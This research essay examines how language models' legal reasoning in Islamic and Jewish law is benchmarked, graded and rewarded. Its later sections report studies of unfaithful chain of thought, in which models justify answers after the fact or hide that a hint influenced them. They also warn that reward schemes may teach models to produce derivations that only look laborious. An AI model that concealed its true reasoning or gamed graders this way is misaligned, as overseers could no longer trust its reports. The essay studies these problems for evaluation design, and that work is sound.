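More than half of the items are only about what a book is or whether it covers a topic. GPT-5 answered 553 of the 718 items (77%) correctly. The published score of 67.65% is lower because it is an average that weights all thirteen tasks equally (the table's first row combines three of them), so the five comparison items count as much as the 267 items about topics.

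This way of averaging also explains GPT-5's apparent gain from examples, the largest among the leading models. Its average score rose from 65.42% to 67.65% because it answered three comparison items correctly instead of one, which added 3.1 points. Its average on the other twelve tasks fell by 0.9 points.

The benchmark also includes 51 questions that contain a false assumption, such as one that calls a major Hanafi book a Maliki work. When the prompt included examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the false assumption in 4 of these questions, GPT-5 in 9 and GPT-OSS-120B in 44. The results table shows that five of the nine models did so in more than 40% of them, though the abstract gives the number as six. This matters for oversight because a model that accepts false assumptions in a question may also accept a grader's mistakes.

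### Twelve items on new facts

Only 12 of the 718 items require a model to apply a rule to new facts. In the published example, a person sells a car they intend to buy from a dealership the following week. The question includes the principle to apply, the ban on selling "what is not in one's possession", and the model must give the principle, the ambiguity and the ruling. According to the reference answer, the sale is invalid, and the seller must acquire the car and then make a new contract with the buyer.

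Because the question states the principle, the model does not have to choose a rationale, the step on which Weiss and Schachter disagreed over cultivated beef. The legal question is also old. In a well-known report, a merchant called Hakim ibn Hizam tells the Prophet that customers ask him for goods he would first have to buy in the market, and the Prophet answers that he must not sell what he does not have. The example replaces the merchant's goods with a car. It is a useful test of whether a model can recognise an old case with modern details, but a Hanafi scholar would not consider the question unsettled.

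Elmahjub and colleagues scored only the final responses, because their dataset contains no reference chains of reasoning. The AI judge could see any reasoning a model produced but gave no marks for it. Reasons can still affect the score, because the reference answers to the harder items include them and a response can lose marks for getting them wrong. But the judge checks whether the response gives the same reasons as the reference, so a sound derivation from a different source would lose marks. A response with the expected reasons would keep its marks even if the model had reached those reasons through a series of mistakes.

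Twelve items are also too few to support comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 10 of them correctly (83.33%) without examples and 7 (58.33%) with examples, and the paper cites this drop as evidence that examples help on some tasks and do harm on others. But if examples made no real difference, and each changed answer was equally likely to get better or worse, three changed answers would still all go in the same direction one time in four. If more than three answers changed, some of them improved, and the evidence for harm is even weaker.

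A result of 10 out of 12 is compatible with a score anywhere from about 55% to 95% on a very large set of similar items, and 7 out of 12 with a score from about 32% to 81%. Estimating that score to within 10 percentage points either way would take nearly a hundred items.

The other models' results also suggest that the drop was noise. GPT-5 fell from 9 correct answers to 6, but DeepSeek R1, Grok-4 and both Llama models each gained two. All nine models together gave 53 correct answers out of 108 without examples and 54 with them.

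### How far the graders agreed

The AI judge's marks are useful only if experts would have given similar ones. To check this, the team drew 140 responses from the moderate and high tiers and gave them to two experts in Islamic law. The experts worked separately, with a written manual, and did not see the judge's marks.

The usual measure of agreement in such a check is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

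$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same mix of marks at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If two scholars each grade 100 rulings and call 80 of them sound and 20 unsound, they might agree that 72 are sound and that 12 are unsound, so $p_o = 0.84$. Two graders who called 80% of rulings sound at random would both say "sound" 64% of the time and both say "unsound" 4% of the time, so $p_e = 0.68$. Kappa is therefore $(0.84 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.5$, which means that the scholars' agreement on 84 rulings is only halfway between the 68 expected by chance and all 100. If each had called 50 rulings sound and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would have been 0.68.

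The two experts reached a kappa of 0.73 on the scores and 0.72 on whether a response contained invented material, which is substantial agreement by the usual conventions. The paper also gives an overall figure of 0.816. This is the average of the AI judge's kappas with each expert on the question of invented material, so it doesn't measure agreement between the experts. The paper describes it as 81.6% agreement, which confuses kappa with the raw agreement rate, $p_o$. With two equally common marks, a kappa of 0.816 would mean that the graders agreed on about 91% of responses.

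The judge's scores agreed with each expert's (0.78 and 0.84) more than the experts' scores agreed with each other. This can happen if the judge stays close to the reference answer while the experts occasionally depart from it in different directions.

Both experts had the reference answer. Under the manual, they had to break it into its core elements and look for each one in the response. The kappa of 0.73 therefore measures how consistently two trained people make that comparison, and they still disagreed fairly often. It does not measure how much scholars agree about a derivation when they have no reference answer.

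The reference answers also need checking, because one expert extracted them. The paper's main example of an invented answer concerns *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. The question asks which conditions Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set for such a contract, according to al-Quduri's eleventh-century manual. The reference answer lists six conditions that the contract must state. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added that the goods must be available and that the parties must specify the place of delivery, and the judge marked both additions as hallucinated.

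But the *Hidaya*, a standard twelfth-century Hanafi manual, attributes seven conditions to Abu Hanifa, and the seventh is to name the place of delivery when the goods are costly to transport. It also requires the goods to be available from the date of the contract until delivery. So both additions are recognised Hanafi law, whether or not they appear on the page the expert used. The model may still have given the wrong answer to the question as set, but it did not invent these conditions. A Hanafi scholar grading without the reference answer might well have accepted them.

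### Why the hardest tier looked easier

When given examples, GPT-5 averaged 76% on the low tier, 54% on the moderate tier and 65% on the high tier. The other leading models also scored lowest on the moderate tier. Elmahjub and colleagues argue that this is because the moderate items require a model to recall the exact contents of a particular passage, which the models have not learned, while the high items let it discuss general principles and so appear more competent than it is.

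If this is right, models should do well on the new-facts items, because the question states the principle and the model only has to apply it. GPT-5 scored 50% on these items when given examples, below its average for the moderate tier, and 75% without examples, well above that average. The difference is only three answers, so these results don't show whether this is right.

The scoring rule could instead explain the gap between the tiers. A response counts as correct only if it contains every core element of the reference answer, and the moderate tier includes many lists. Suppose a model gets each element right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will produce a complete list of six conditions 53% of the time, but a complete explanation with two core elements 81% of the time. So a gap of this size could appear even if the model knew both kinds of material equally well.

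The published error rates partly support this. When given examples, GPT-5 produced 16 correct lists of conditions out of 34 (47%) and 49 correct rationales out of 63 (78%). Its rates of completely wrong answers were much closer, at 6 lists (18%) and 9 rationales (14%). Most of the gap comes from partly correct answers, which made up 12 of the lists (35%) but only 5 of the rationales (8%).

Memory probably matters as well. Half of GPT-5's partly correct lists contained something the judge considered invented, which suggests that the model was filling gaps with plausible material, though the *salam* example is a reason not to trust every such judgment. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the model the page the question refers to. If memory is the problem, scores on the lists should rise sharply. If the problem is that longer lists give more chances for error, the model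 should still do worse on long lists than on short ones.

The paper also claims, more strongly, that wordy reasoning on the hard items hides the models' lack of knowledge. It has little evidence for this, because nobody graded the reasoning. A model might reach a correct rationale through real competence in the school's methods, a half-remembered textbook or a lucky generalisation, and its final answer would look the same in each case.

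### FiqhQA and IslamicMMLU

In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) tested six older models on the FiqhQA benchmark. They took 120 questions about worship and family matters from an encyclopedia published in Kuwait and asked each one in English and Arabic for each of the four major Sunni schools, for a total of 960 items. They deliberately chose established rulings and left out fatwas, which depend more on the circumstances of a case.

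The best model, GPT-4o, gave fully correct answers to 46% of the English questions. It scored 56% for the Hanafi school, 49% for the Hanbali, 41% for the Shafi'i and 37% for the Maliki. The researchers suspect that the web contains more Hanafi material. In Arabic its score fell to 28%, although the questions and answers were originally in Arabic. Even on settled law, how accurately a model states the rules can depend on the school and the language. An experimenter who gave the same model new questions from two schools would first need to measure its accuracy on each school's settled rules, or they might mistake missing knowledge for bad reasoning.

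Atif and colleagues also tested whether models would decline to answer when unsure. On a tenth of the questions, they told the models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and warned them that they would otherwise go to jail. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined about 90% of the time and was wrong about 1% of the time. In English, with the same warning, it declined 20% of the time and was wrong 40% of the time. GPT-4o never declined in English and got nearly half the questions wrong. There were only 48 questions in each language, but Gemini's difference between languages is too large to be a sampling accident.

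In FiqhQA, "I don't know" means that the model lacks an answer that the school has. On an unsettled question, a careful scholar might instead say that the school has not ruled, and then tentatively derive an answer. FiqhQA contains no questions that call for this response. The researchers describe completely new questions as a greater challenge than the ones they set.

Newer models do much better on multiple-choice questions. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models between December 2025 and March 2026, including GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3. Its benchmark has 10,013 questions in Arabic on the Qur'an, Islamic law and the reports about the Prophet. On the 3,200 legal questions with a single right answer, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.1%, GPT-5.2 85.9% and GPT-4o 78.5%. These legal questions come from one encyclopedia of the four schools, and random guessing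 scores 25%. Developers have since released stronger models, so all of these scores are best read as a record of what systems knew at the time.

The part of IslamicMMLU most relevant to unsettled questions is a set of 800 items with no single right answer. Each item asks for the ruling on a topic without naming a school, and each of the four options is correct according to a different school. A model that favours no school should choose each school's ruling about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came very close to that, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time.

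Abdelaal and colleagues report that, after they corrected for testing 26 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a statistically significant preference for one school. Its chi-squared value, which measures how far the counts depart from an even split, was 16.06. The 35.6% reported for GPT-5.1 does not fit this result. If GPT-5.1 answered all 800 items and chose one school that often, its chi-squared value would be at least 48. Either the percentage is wrong or the calculation left out most of the items, so the claim about which models lean towards a school needs checking.

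The design is still useful because it measures a tendency in the answers without requiring the experimenter to decide which school is right. An overseer could use the same method on disputed questions to check whether a model regularly favors one group of authorities. But an even split is a poor ideal for answering an individual, since a model that divided its answers equally among the four schools would give a Maliki the Maliki ruling only a quarter of the time. A competent scholar would first ask which school the person follows, which the format does not allow. The test also records only the option a model selects, so a grader cannot assess its reasons.

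### One trial on a question with almost no literature

The nearest thing to a test on an unsettled question comes from Jewish law. In 2023 Michael Broyde, a rabbi and law professor at Emory University, asked ChatGPT a question about which scholars had written almost nothing. He chose the question and judged the answer himself. Unlike the three benchmarks, this trial required a trained scholar to assess an AI system's answer on a point that the codes and the responsa had not settled.

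However, Broyde had already published a conclusion on the question, which gave him something close to a reference answer of his own and makes the trial less open than it looks. He may have read arguments that reached his conclusion more generously than others, even if he tried not to. His knowledge of the problem would also help him notice missing sources that a colleague new to the question would overlook. His judgement is therefore a poor guide to how graders perform when none of them has solved the problem beforehand.

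If the model's training data included Broyde's article, the model could have repeated his argument instead of deriving its own. An experimenter can reduce this risk by choosing a question on which nobody has published.

A single question also gives almost no evidence of how often a model succeeds. A model that reasons soundly on only one new question in five will still pass a one-question test a fifth of the time. And the scholar who chooses the question will naturally pick a problem he knows well and finds interesting, and such problems may be easier or harder than the ones ordinary people bring to a rabbi.

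Broyde was the only grader, so his verdict cannot be checked against anyone else's to see how much of it depended on him rather than on the answer. He also knew that a machine had written the answer. A stronger trial would ask several scholars who had never written on the question to grade derivations by people and by AI systems, without telling them which were which.

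## Rewarding the reasoning or the conclusion

IslamicLegalBench marks a model's final answer against a reference answer. Unsettled questions have no reference answer, so a developer who wants to train a model on them must decide what the grader should reward.

### A reward with two parts

Suppose a grader gives each ruling a score $S$ for its steps and a score $A$ for its answer, both between 0 and 1, and the developer trains the model on a weighted sum:

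$$R = wS + (1-w)A$$

Outcome supervision rewards an AI system only for its final answer ($w = 0$), while process supervision rewards it for the steps of its reasoning ($w = 1$).

The grader also needs a rule for turning marks on single steps into $S$. If one step in a twelve-step derivation misreads a verse and the ruling depends on that reading, the ruling has no support, but averaging the marks still gives 11/12, or 0.92. Multiplying the marks gives 0, which suits a chain of reasoning better. But multiplying also lowers the scores of long derivations, since a grader who is 95% sure of each of twelve steps would give the whole chain only 0.54. Under either rule, leaving out an important source doesn't lower the score unless the grader notices the gap and marks it separately.

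On a settled question, $A$ comes from the school's accepted ruling. On an unsettled one, the developer can drop $A$ by setting $w$ to 1, or replace it with the grader's opinion of the conclusion. Using the grader's opinion brings back the problem that Wen and colleagues describe, because the model learns which conclusions graders like. Dropping $A$ is cleaner, but the reward then depends entirely on $S$, which is also a human judgement.

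### What the mathematics experiments could check

The best-known comparisons of the two methods used mathematics and models far weaker than today's. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used school problems with whole-number answers, 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. They trained one model on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another on full solutions written by people. The two models got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% for the first and 22.3% for the second. But when raters read solutions that had the right answer, they found mistakes in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still gave the correct answer, 12.

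The raters disagreed about nearly a quarter of the answer-trained model's solutions. Both found a mistake in 7.9% of them, and at least one did in 31.7%. If they flagged mistakes equally often, Cohen's kappa was only about 0.25, even though they were marking school arithmetic and had a reference solution.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the team trained a reward model on the marks. When this model picked the most promising of 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems, its pick was right 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions that the models could not have seen, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team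 also ran a smaller comparison on identical data, with the large step-trained reward model replacing the human labellers, and training on steps again gave better results.

Both teams had the right answers during labelling as well as for the final test. The raters in Uesato and colleagues' study saw a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer and mostly showed them convincing solutions that had reached a wrong one, so a labeller usually knew there was a mistake to find. Later methods don't use human labellers but still need the right answer. As *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, they have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches that answer.

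The experiments show that grading the steps of reasoning, or process supervision, helps when somebody knows the answer. Uesato and colleagues also recommend it where no reliable measure of the outcome exists, but they did not test this. Lightman and colleagues say it is unknown how far their result extends beyond mathematics.

Outcome supervision probably also works better in mathematics than it would on rulings, because bad reasoning seldom leads to the right whole number, while a ruling often has only two possible conclusions, permitted or forbidden. Suppose half of all derivations are sound and always reach the right conclusion. If the unsound ones reach it 5% of the time, fewer than 5% of rewarded derivations are unsound. If they reach it half the time, a third of rewarded derivations are unsound.

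### Four combinations

A derivation can be sound or unsound, and the grader can accept or reject its conclusion.

| | Conclusion accepted | Conclusion rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Both rewards teach the model to reason this way again | A reward for the answer teaches it to avoid good reasoning; a reward for steps teaches it to continue |
| **Unsound reasoning** | A reward for the answer teaches it to repeat the bad steps; a reward for steps teaches it to drop them | Both discourage the derivation; only marks for steps locate the mistake |

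Auerbach thought Karelitz's argument against using electric switches on the Sabbath was unsound, but he accepted its conclusion. If he had graded the argument by its conclusion, he would have rewarded it.

The table assumes that the grader marks the steps without regard to where they lead. Psychologists have found that people accept an argument more readily when they believe its conclusion, an effect called belief bias. Suppose a sound derivation deserves 0.8 and a flawed one 0.6, and the grader adds 0.15 for a welcome conclusion and subtracts 0.15 for an unwelcome one. The sound derivation of an unwelcome ruling then gets 0.65, and the flawed derivation of a welcome ruling gets 0.75. Setting $w$ to 1 doesn't prevent this, because the grader's opinion of the answer has already affected $S$. The flawed derivation scores higher whenever the gap in quality is smaller than the two adjustments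 combined, here 0.3.

Hiding the final ruling from graders would seldom help, since a scholar can usually infer it from the derivation. An experimenter could instead measure how much the ruling biases graders by giving them derivations of similar quality that argue for opposite rulings.

### The judge's two rewards

In Islamic tradition, a judge who exerts himself to reach a ruling has two rewards if he is right and one if he is mistaken. Al-Bukhari and Muslim, who compiled the two most respected Sunni collections of reports about the Prophet, both record this rule from his companion Amr ibn al-As.

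This looks like the weighted sum with equal weights, but al-Nawawi's commentary on Muslim's collection changes the arithmetic. He explains that a judge who is right earns one reward for the effort and one for being right. He then limits the saying to qualified judges. An unqualified person who rules earns nothing and sins, even if the ruling is correct, because he was right by accident. Let $E$ be 1 if a qualified judge made a proper effort and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 if the ruling is correct. Al-Nawawi's rule is then

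$$R = E(1 + C)$$

A lucky guess scores zero under this rule, while the weighted sum would give it $1-w$. A developer training on settled questions could copy the rule by counting the answer only when the steps pass.

Jurists disagreed about what the mistaken judge gets wrong. The plainer reading is that each case has one right ruling and he missed it. Others held that every qualified jurist is right, and some of them took the mistake to be about the facts, such as who really owned the disputed goods. (Whether unsettled questions have a single right answer affects how to treat disagreement between graders.)

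On either reading, God gives both rewards and knows the judge's effort and the answer. A human grading a new ruling can reward only effort, and can judge that effort only from the text. A model trained for that reward could learn to write long derivations that look laborious.

### The Oven of Akhnai

In a well-known story in the Talmud (Bava Metzia 59b), the sages heard the right answer and rejected it. They were debating whether an oven that had been cut into sections and reassembled with sand between them could become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer said it could not, and his colleagues said it could. He gave every argument he had, and they accepted none. He then called on a carob tree to prove him right, and it moved. A stream flowed backwards and the walls of the study hall leaned, but his colleagues denied that any of this proved a point of law. Finally a heavenly voice asked why they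 were arguing with Rabbi Eliezer, since the law follows his view everywhere. Rabbi Joshua answered with a phrase from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah, a later sage, explained that God had already given the Torah at Sinai, and that under its rules the sages must follow the majority.

On one reading, the voice was right about the oven and the sages were right to ignore it. Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century commentator, held that God had left the law to the sages' judgement, even where their judgement departs from the truth. On this view, the majority's procedure makes a ruling correct, and a score given to the answer from outside that procedure has no authority. This may suit a legal system, but it is dangerous for questions of fact such as whether an AI system is safe, because reviewers' votes don't change the answer.

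Maimonides drew a narrower rule about evidence, that revelation cannot settle a point of law. He held that a prophet who claims God told him how to decide one is a false prophet. Nissim ben Jacob, who taught in eleventh-century Kairouan, suggested that the voice came to test whether the sages would give up their rule. If so, the voice was not evidence about the oven, and a grader who trusted it would have failed the test.

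The Tosafot, medieval glosses on the Talmud, ask why the sages did accept a heavenly voice in another dispute, one that favoured the school of Hillel over the school of Shammai. One answer is that Hillel's school already had the majority. On that view, a heavenly voice can resolve a doubt but cannot overrule the normal procedure.

After the vote, the sages burned everything that Rabbi Eliezer had declared pure and banned him, and disasters followed. The Talmud tells the story in a discussion of the harm people do with words, so some readers take it as a warning about how a majority treats a dissenter. A grader can reject a colleague's conclusion and still record that his arguments were good, but the sages did not do this for Rabbi Eliezer.

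### Scoring moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) applies process scoring to moral dilemmas in which several conclusions are defensible. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. Every criterion has a weight $p_j$ from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical merit, and an AI judge checks a model's reasoning against each one. The score comes to

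$$s = \frac{\sum_j r_j |p_j|}{\sum_j |p_j|}$$

where $r_j$ is 1 if the reasoning shows the merit or avoids the fault, and −1 otherwise. With weights of 3, 2 and −3, reasoning that shows the first merit, lacks the second and avoids the fault scores $(3 - 2 + 3)/8 = 0.5$.

Unlike marking the written steps, this method can catch omissions. Nearly 39% of the criteria test whether the reasoning identifies a relevant consideration. For a ruling on cultured meat, the nine groups of sources that Bartov and Fuchs list would be a good start for such criteria. But somebody has to think of each consideration in advance, and on a new question the experts may miss the one that matters.

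To check that the criteria did not favour particular conclusions, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning for both sides of 30 dilemmas. One group argued for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another argued for the alternative. Their average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. But this comparison would miss the bias that matters most for rulings, where each set of criteria favours its writer's own conclusion. Random assignment would spread the favoured conclusions over both groups, so the averages would still be about equal. A better check would record which conclusion each criteria writer preferred and test whether reasoning for it scored higher.

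The models, all from 2025, satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. In a later summary, also titled *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) describe a dilemma about a chess tutor in which students rely so heavily on an AI system that they have stopped thinking for themselves, but might lose a tournament if they get less help. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the harm to learning and then left it out of its answer, while GPT-5 mini weighed the two concerns and proposed a compromise.

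Handoko and colleagues suggest training models on these criteria, but this might teach models to write longer answers. Smaller models already often outscore larger ones from the same family, perhaps because they write out more of their thinking and so meet more criteria. The benchmark has a second version that corrects for length, and a developer who trained on the criteria would need a similar correction.

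In a separate set of 150 examples, models must reason within one of five moral theories, much as an insider grader checks whether a ruling follows from a school's principles. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 56.7% on contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements between self-interested people. Scores would probably differ in a similar way between schools of law.

### Rejecting a bad answer for the right reason

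A grader can reject an unsound derivation without finding the error in it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents collections of solutions in which experts marked the errors, so that a judge's verdict and explanation can be scored separately. GPT-4o spotted flawed answers to hard science questions about as well as other models did, but it was worse at saying what the flaw was.

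The hardest test used arguments about whether a computer program was correct. Each argument reached the right verdict for a wrong reason, like an unsound derivation of an accepted ruling. The best model identified the flaw in 40.1% of these arguments and human experts did in 26.4%, compared with 76.8% and 59.6% on a broader set of flawed arguments. The marking may explain part of the humans' low score, since an explanation counted only if it matched the one on record and the experts often disagreed. Still, the drop fits the idea that people stop looking for mistakes once they agree with the conclusion.

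The collection also includes 40 solutions to questions of American contract and evidence law. Experts and the best model were equally good at identifying which sentences contained errors, but the experts' explanations matched the recorded error only 58.7% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the model. Both figures are rough because there were so few solutions.

An experiment on rulings should ask graders to name the faulty step and say what is wrong with it. If the experimenter recorded only acceptance or rejection, a scholar who rejected flawed derivations because he disliked their conclusion would seem to have caught every flaw. Under process supervision, a grader who marks the wrong step also teaches the model to drop a sound one.

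### When the written reasoning did not produce the answer

Even a grader who marks every step correctly sees only the written reasoning, and the model may have reached its answer some other way. Researchers call this written reasoning the model's chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In the first, the steps do not properly connect to the question or the answer, which a careful grader can often see. In the second, the model constructs a justification for an answer it already has, and the justification may read well.

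*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for after-the-fact justifications by asking 15 models the same question in both directions. Asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing that such a comparison makes no sense between continents. Such contradictions appeared in 13.5% of 4,834 question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Some of them may not be after-the-fact justifications, because rewording a question may also change which facts a model recalls.

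Other experiments add a hint to the question and check whether the model discloses using it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which covers 12 models that anyone can download, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was only 53.9% for hints that encourage a model to agree with someone. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in the answer shown to the user, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. A questioner who adds that their company has already built the factory gives a hint of this sort, and a scholar who reads only the finished derivation may never learn that it affected the conclusion.

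A single ruling can be judged by its stated reasons even if they did not produce it. A posek (a rabbi who rules on Jewish law) may sense the right ruling first and find the argument later, and his colleagues still judge the argument. But an overseer also wants to know how an AI system will rule on thousands of cases that nobody will read. If the stated reasons do not determine the rulings, approval of those reasons is little evidence of how the system will rule in those cases, and rewarding the reasoning steps may only teach the model to write better ones.

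According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods.

### Changing the facts

A grader who doesn't know which ruling is right can still test whether a ruling depends on its stated rationale. If it does, the ruling should change when the grader changes a fact that is decisive under the rationale, and stay the same when the grader instead changes a fact that is irrelevant under it.

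Muslim jurists have long used a similar test to find the rationale of a settled rule. Grape juice is permitted, becomes forbidden when it ferments into wine, and is permitted again if it turns to vinegar by itself. The prohibition comes and goes with the power to intoxicate, which suggests that this power is the rationale. Critics of the method objected that the smell of wine comes and goes with the prohibition too. Anyone who changes the facts of a case therefore has to check that nothing else changes with them.

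Suppose a model permits meat grown from the cells of a slaughtered cow. The Orthodox Union requires slaughter and Nevins does not. If the cow had not been slaughtered, a model that follows the Orthodox Union's reasoning should forbid the meat, while one that follows Nevins's should still permit it.

| Change to the case | Derivation that follows the Orthodox Union | Derivation that follows Nevins |
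|---|---|---|
| The cells come from a living cow | Should now forbid | Should still permit |
| The cells come from a pig | Should now forbid | Should now forbid |
| The cow is of another breed | Should still permit | Should still permit |

The grader should write down these predictions before seeing the new rulings, and run each case several times, each time in a fresh conversation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that changes in spacing, capital letters or punctuation can alter a model's answer, so the grader should also reword the original case as a control. Suppose the ruling changes in 17 of 20 runs when the cow is alive and in 4 of 20 when only the breed differs. If rewording the original case also changes the ruling in 4 of 20 runs, the model is merely unsteady. If rewording never changes it, the breed may have an influence that the derivation doesn't mention, and the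 grader should run more cases.

The closest large experiment comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with similar cases that differed in one or two facts. Other AI models then predicted each model's answer to the changed case, with and without reading its explanation of the original answer. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

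$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, and the score is 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations carried information about how the models decide. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger.

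But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. A grader who read only the original answer would have thought it applied a respectable principle correctly.

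Mayne and colleagues also warn against changes that require outside knowledge. If the new case replaces the cow with a rare antelope, a wrong ruling may show only that the model lacks information about whether the antelope is kosher. Changing one fact at a time can also miss reasoning that depends on a combination of facts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines a variant in which the model proposes a change that would alter its answer. If this were applied to rulings, the grader could test the model's prediction about itself.

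A legal ruling may have two independent grounds, which makes the reasoning harder to grade. A derivation might forbid a product both because its cells came from a living animal and because it grew in blood. Removing one ground should leave the ruling unchanged, so the grader has to check whether the stated rationale is the only one before predicting that the ruling will change.

A model can also pass the test by consistently applying a rationale that the school would reject. For example, if it applied the rule that meat is kosher when the cow is brown, its rulings would change only with the cow's colour. The test would not detect the error, so a scholar would still have to point out that a cow's colour is irrelevant to the law.

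## Telling legitimate disagreement from grading error

Every check described so far relies at some point on a scholar's judgement, and a second scholar may judge the same derivation differently. Suppose one grader gives a new ruling 9 out of 10 and another gives it 3. The experimenter should correct a mark that was given by mistake, but if both marks are legitimate, changing either one loses information about the school.

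### Four reasons for a split

Graders may disagree because they belong to different schools of Islamic law. If a derivation forbids trading iron for a different amount of iron, a Hanafi scholar will accept it and a Shafi'i scholar will reject it, but neither has made a grading error.

They may also belong to the same school but weigh its principles differently. Orthodox scholars, for example, disagree over whether the benefits of cultivated meat should influence the law.

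Graders who understand a derivation the same way may still apply different standards. For example, one may take off a point for a missing source while another takes off five, or one may give any competent work a 7 while another gives it a 5.

Finally, one of the graders may be wrong, for example by marking down Chief Rabbi Lau's ruling without knowing that the cells came from an embryo.

### Splitting the score

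To tell legitimate disagreement from grading error, an experimenter needs several graders from each school to mark the same derivations independently. The graders should mark them again some weeks later, with others mixed in so that they are less likely to remember their first marks. They should also give a written reason for every mark.

Each mark $x$ for a derivation then splits into four parts:

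$$x = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_{\text{school}} - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_{\text{grader}} - \bar{x}_{\text{school}}) + (x - \bar{x}_{\text{grader}})$$

The first part of the mark is the overall average $\bar{x}$, which is attributed to the answer. The next two parts are how far the average for the grader's school differs from the overall average and how far the grader's average differs from the school's. The remainder is how far this mark differs from the grader's average for the same derivation.

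| Grader | School | First mark | Second mark | Grader's average | School's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hanafi | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| B | Hanafi | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| C | Shafi'i | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | Shafi'i | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The overall average is 5.5, so B's second mark splits into $5.5 + 2.5 - 1 - 1 = 6$. If the experimenter squares each part except the average and sums the squares over all eight marks, differences between schools account for 81% of the variation, differences between graders of one school for 13%, and the remainder for 6%.

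Four graders are too few to make this result reliable. If schools made no difference, the two most generous graders would come from the same school one time in three. With five graders from each school, the five most generous would all come from one school one time in 126.

The experimenter also cannot tell from a single derivation whether B is stricter than A or objects to something in that particular argument, so they have to compare the two graders' marks over many derivations. If B marks everything about two points lower, B is stricter, and the experimenter can adjust for that. If B gives lower marks only to derivations that argue from public interest, B probably gives that principle less weight.

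The remainder captures carelessness and changes of mind, but it misses stable errors. A scholar who misreads a verse today will probably misread it the same way next month, and the mistake will look like a firm opinion in the marks. The written reasons are the best chance of exposing it. After recording the independent marks, the experimenter could show each grader the others' reasons and ask whether they want to change their marks. Someone who overlooked a source will often withdraw the mark, while someone who weighs principles differently will usually keep it. Because junior scholars may give way to senior ones, the reasons should circulate without names.

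The experimenter should also ask each grader whether the ruling is right by the grader's own school, and whether it follows from the teachings of the school the derivation is supposed to use. A Shafi'i scholar can answer no to the first question about the iron and yes to the second. If graders from different schools still disagree on the second question, some of them may not know the other school well enough to judge.

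### Is every qualified jurist correct?

Whether a difference in weighing can be a mistake depends on whether the question has a right answer. Muslim jurists argued about this for centuries under the heading "Is every *mujtahid* (a jurist qualified to derive rulings from the sources) correct?" Mirza al-Qummi, a Shi'i jurist who died in 1816, still discussed it, and Anchassi and Gleave (2024) present his discussion in *'Is Every Mujtahid Correct?' and the Implications of Holding Incorrect Theological Beliefs*. *The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct* (2023) states the question more clearly, asking whether there is a right answer at all when the revealed sources give no clear answer and leave room for disagreement.

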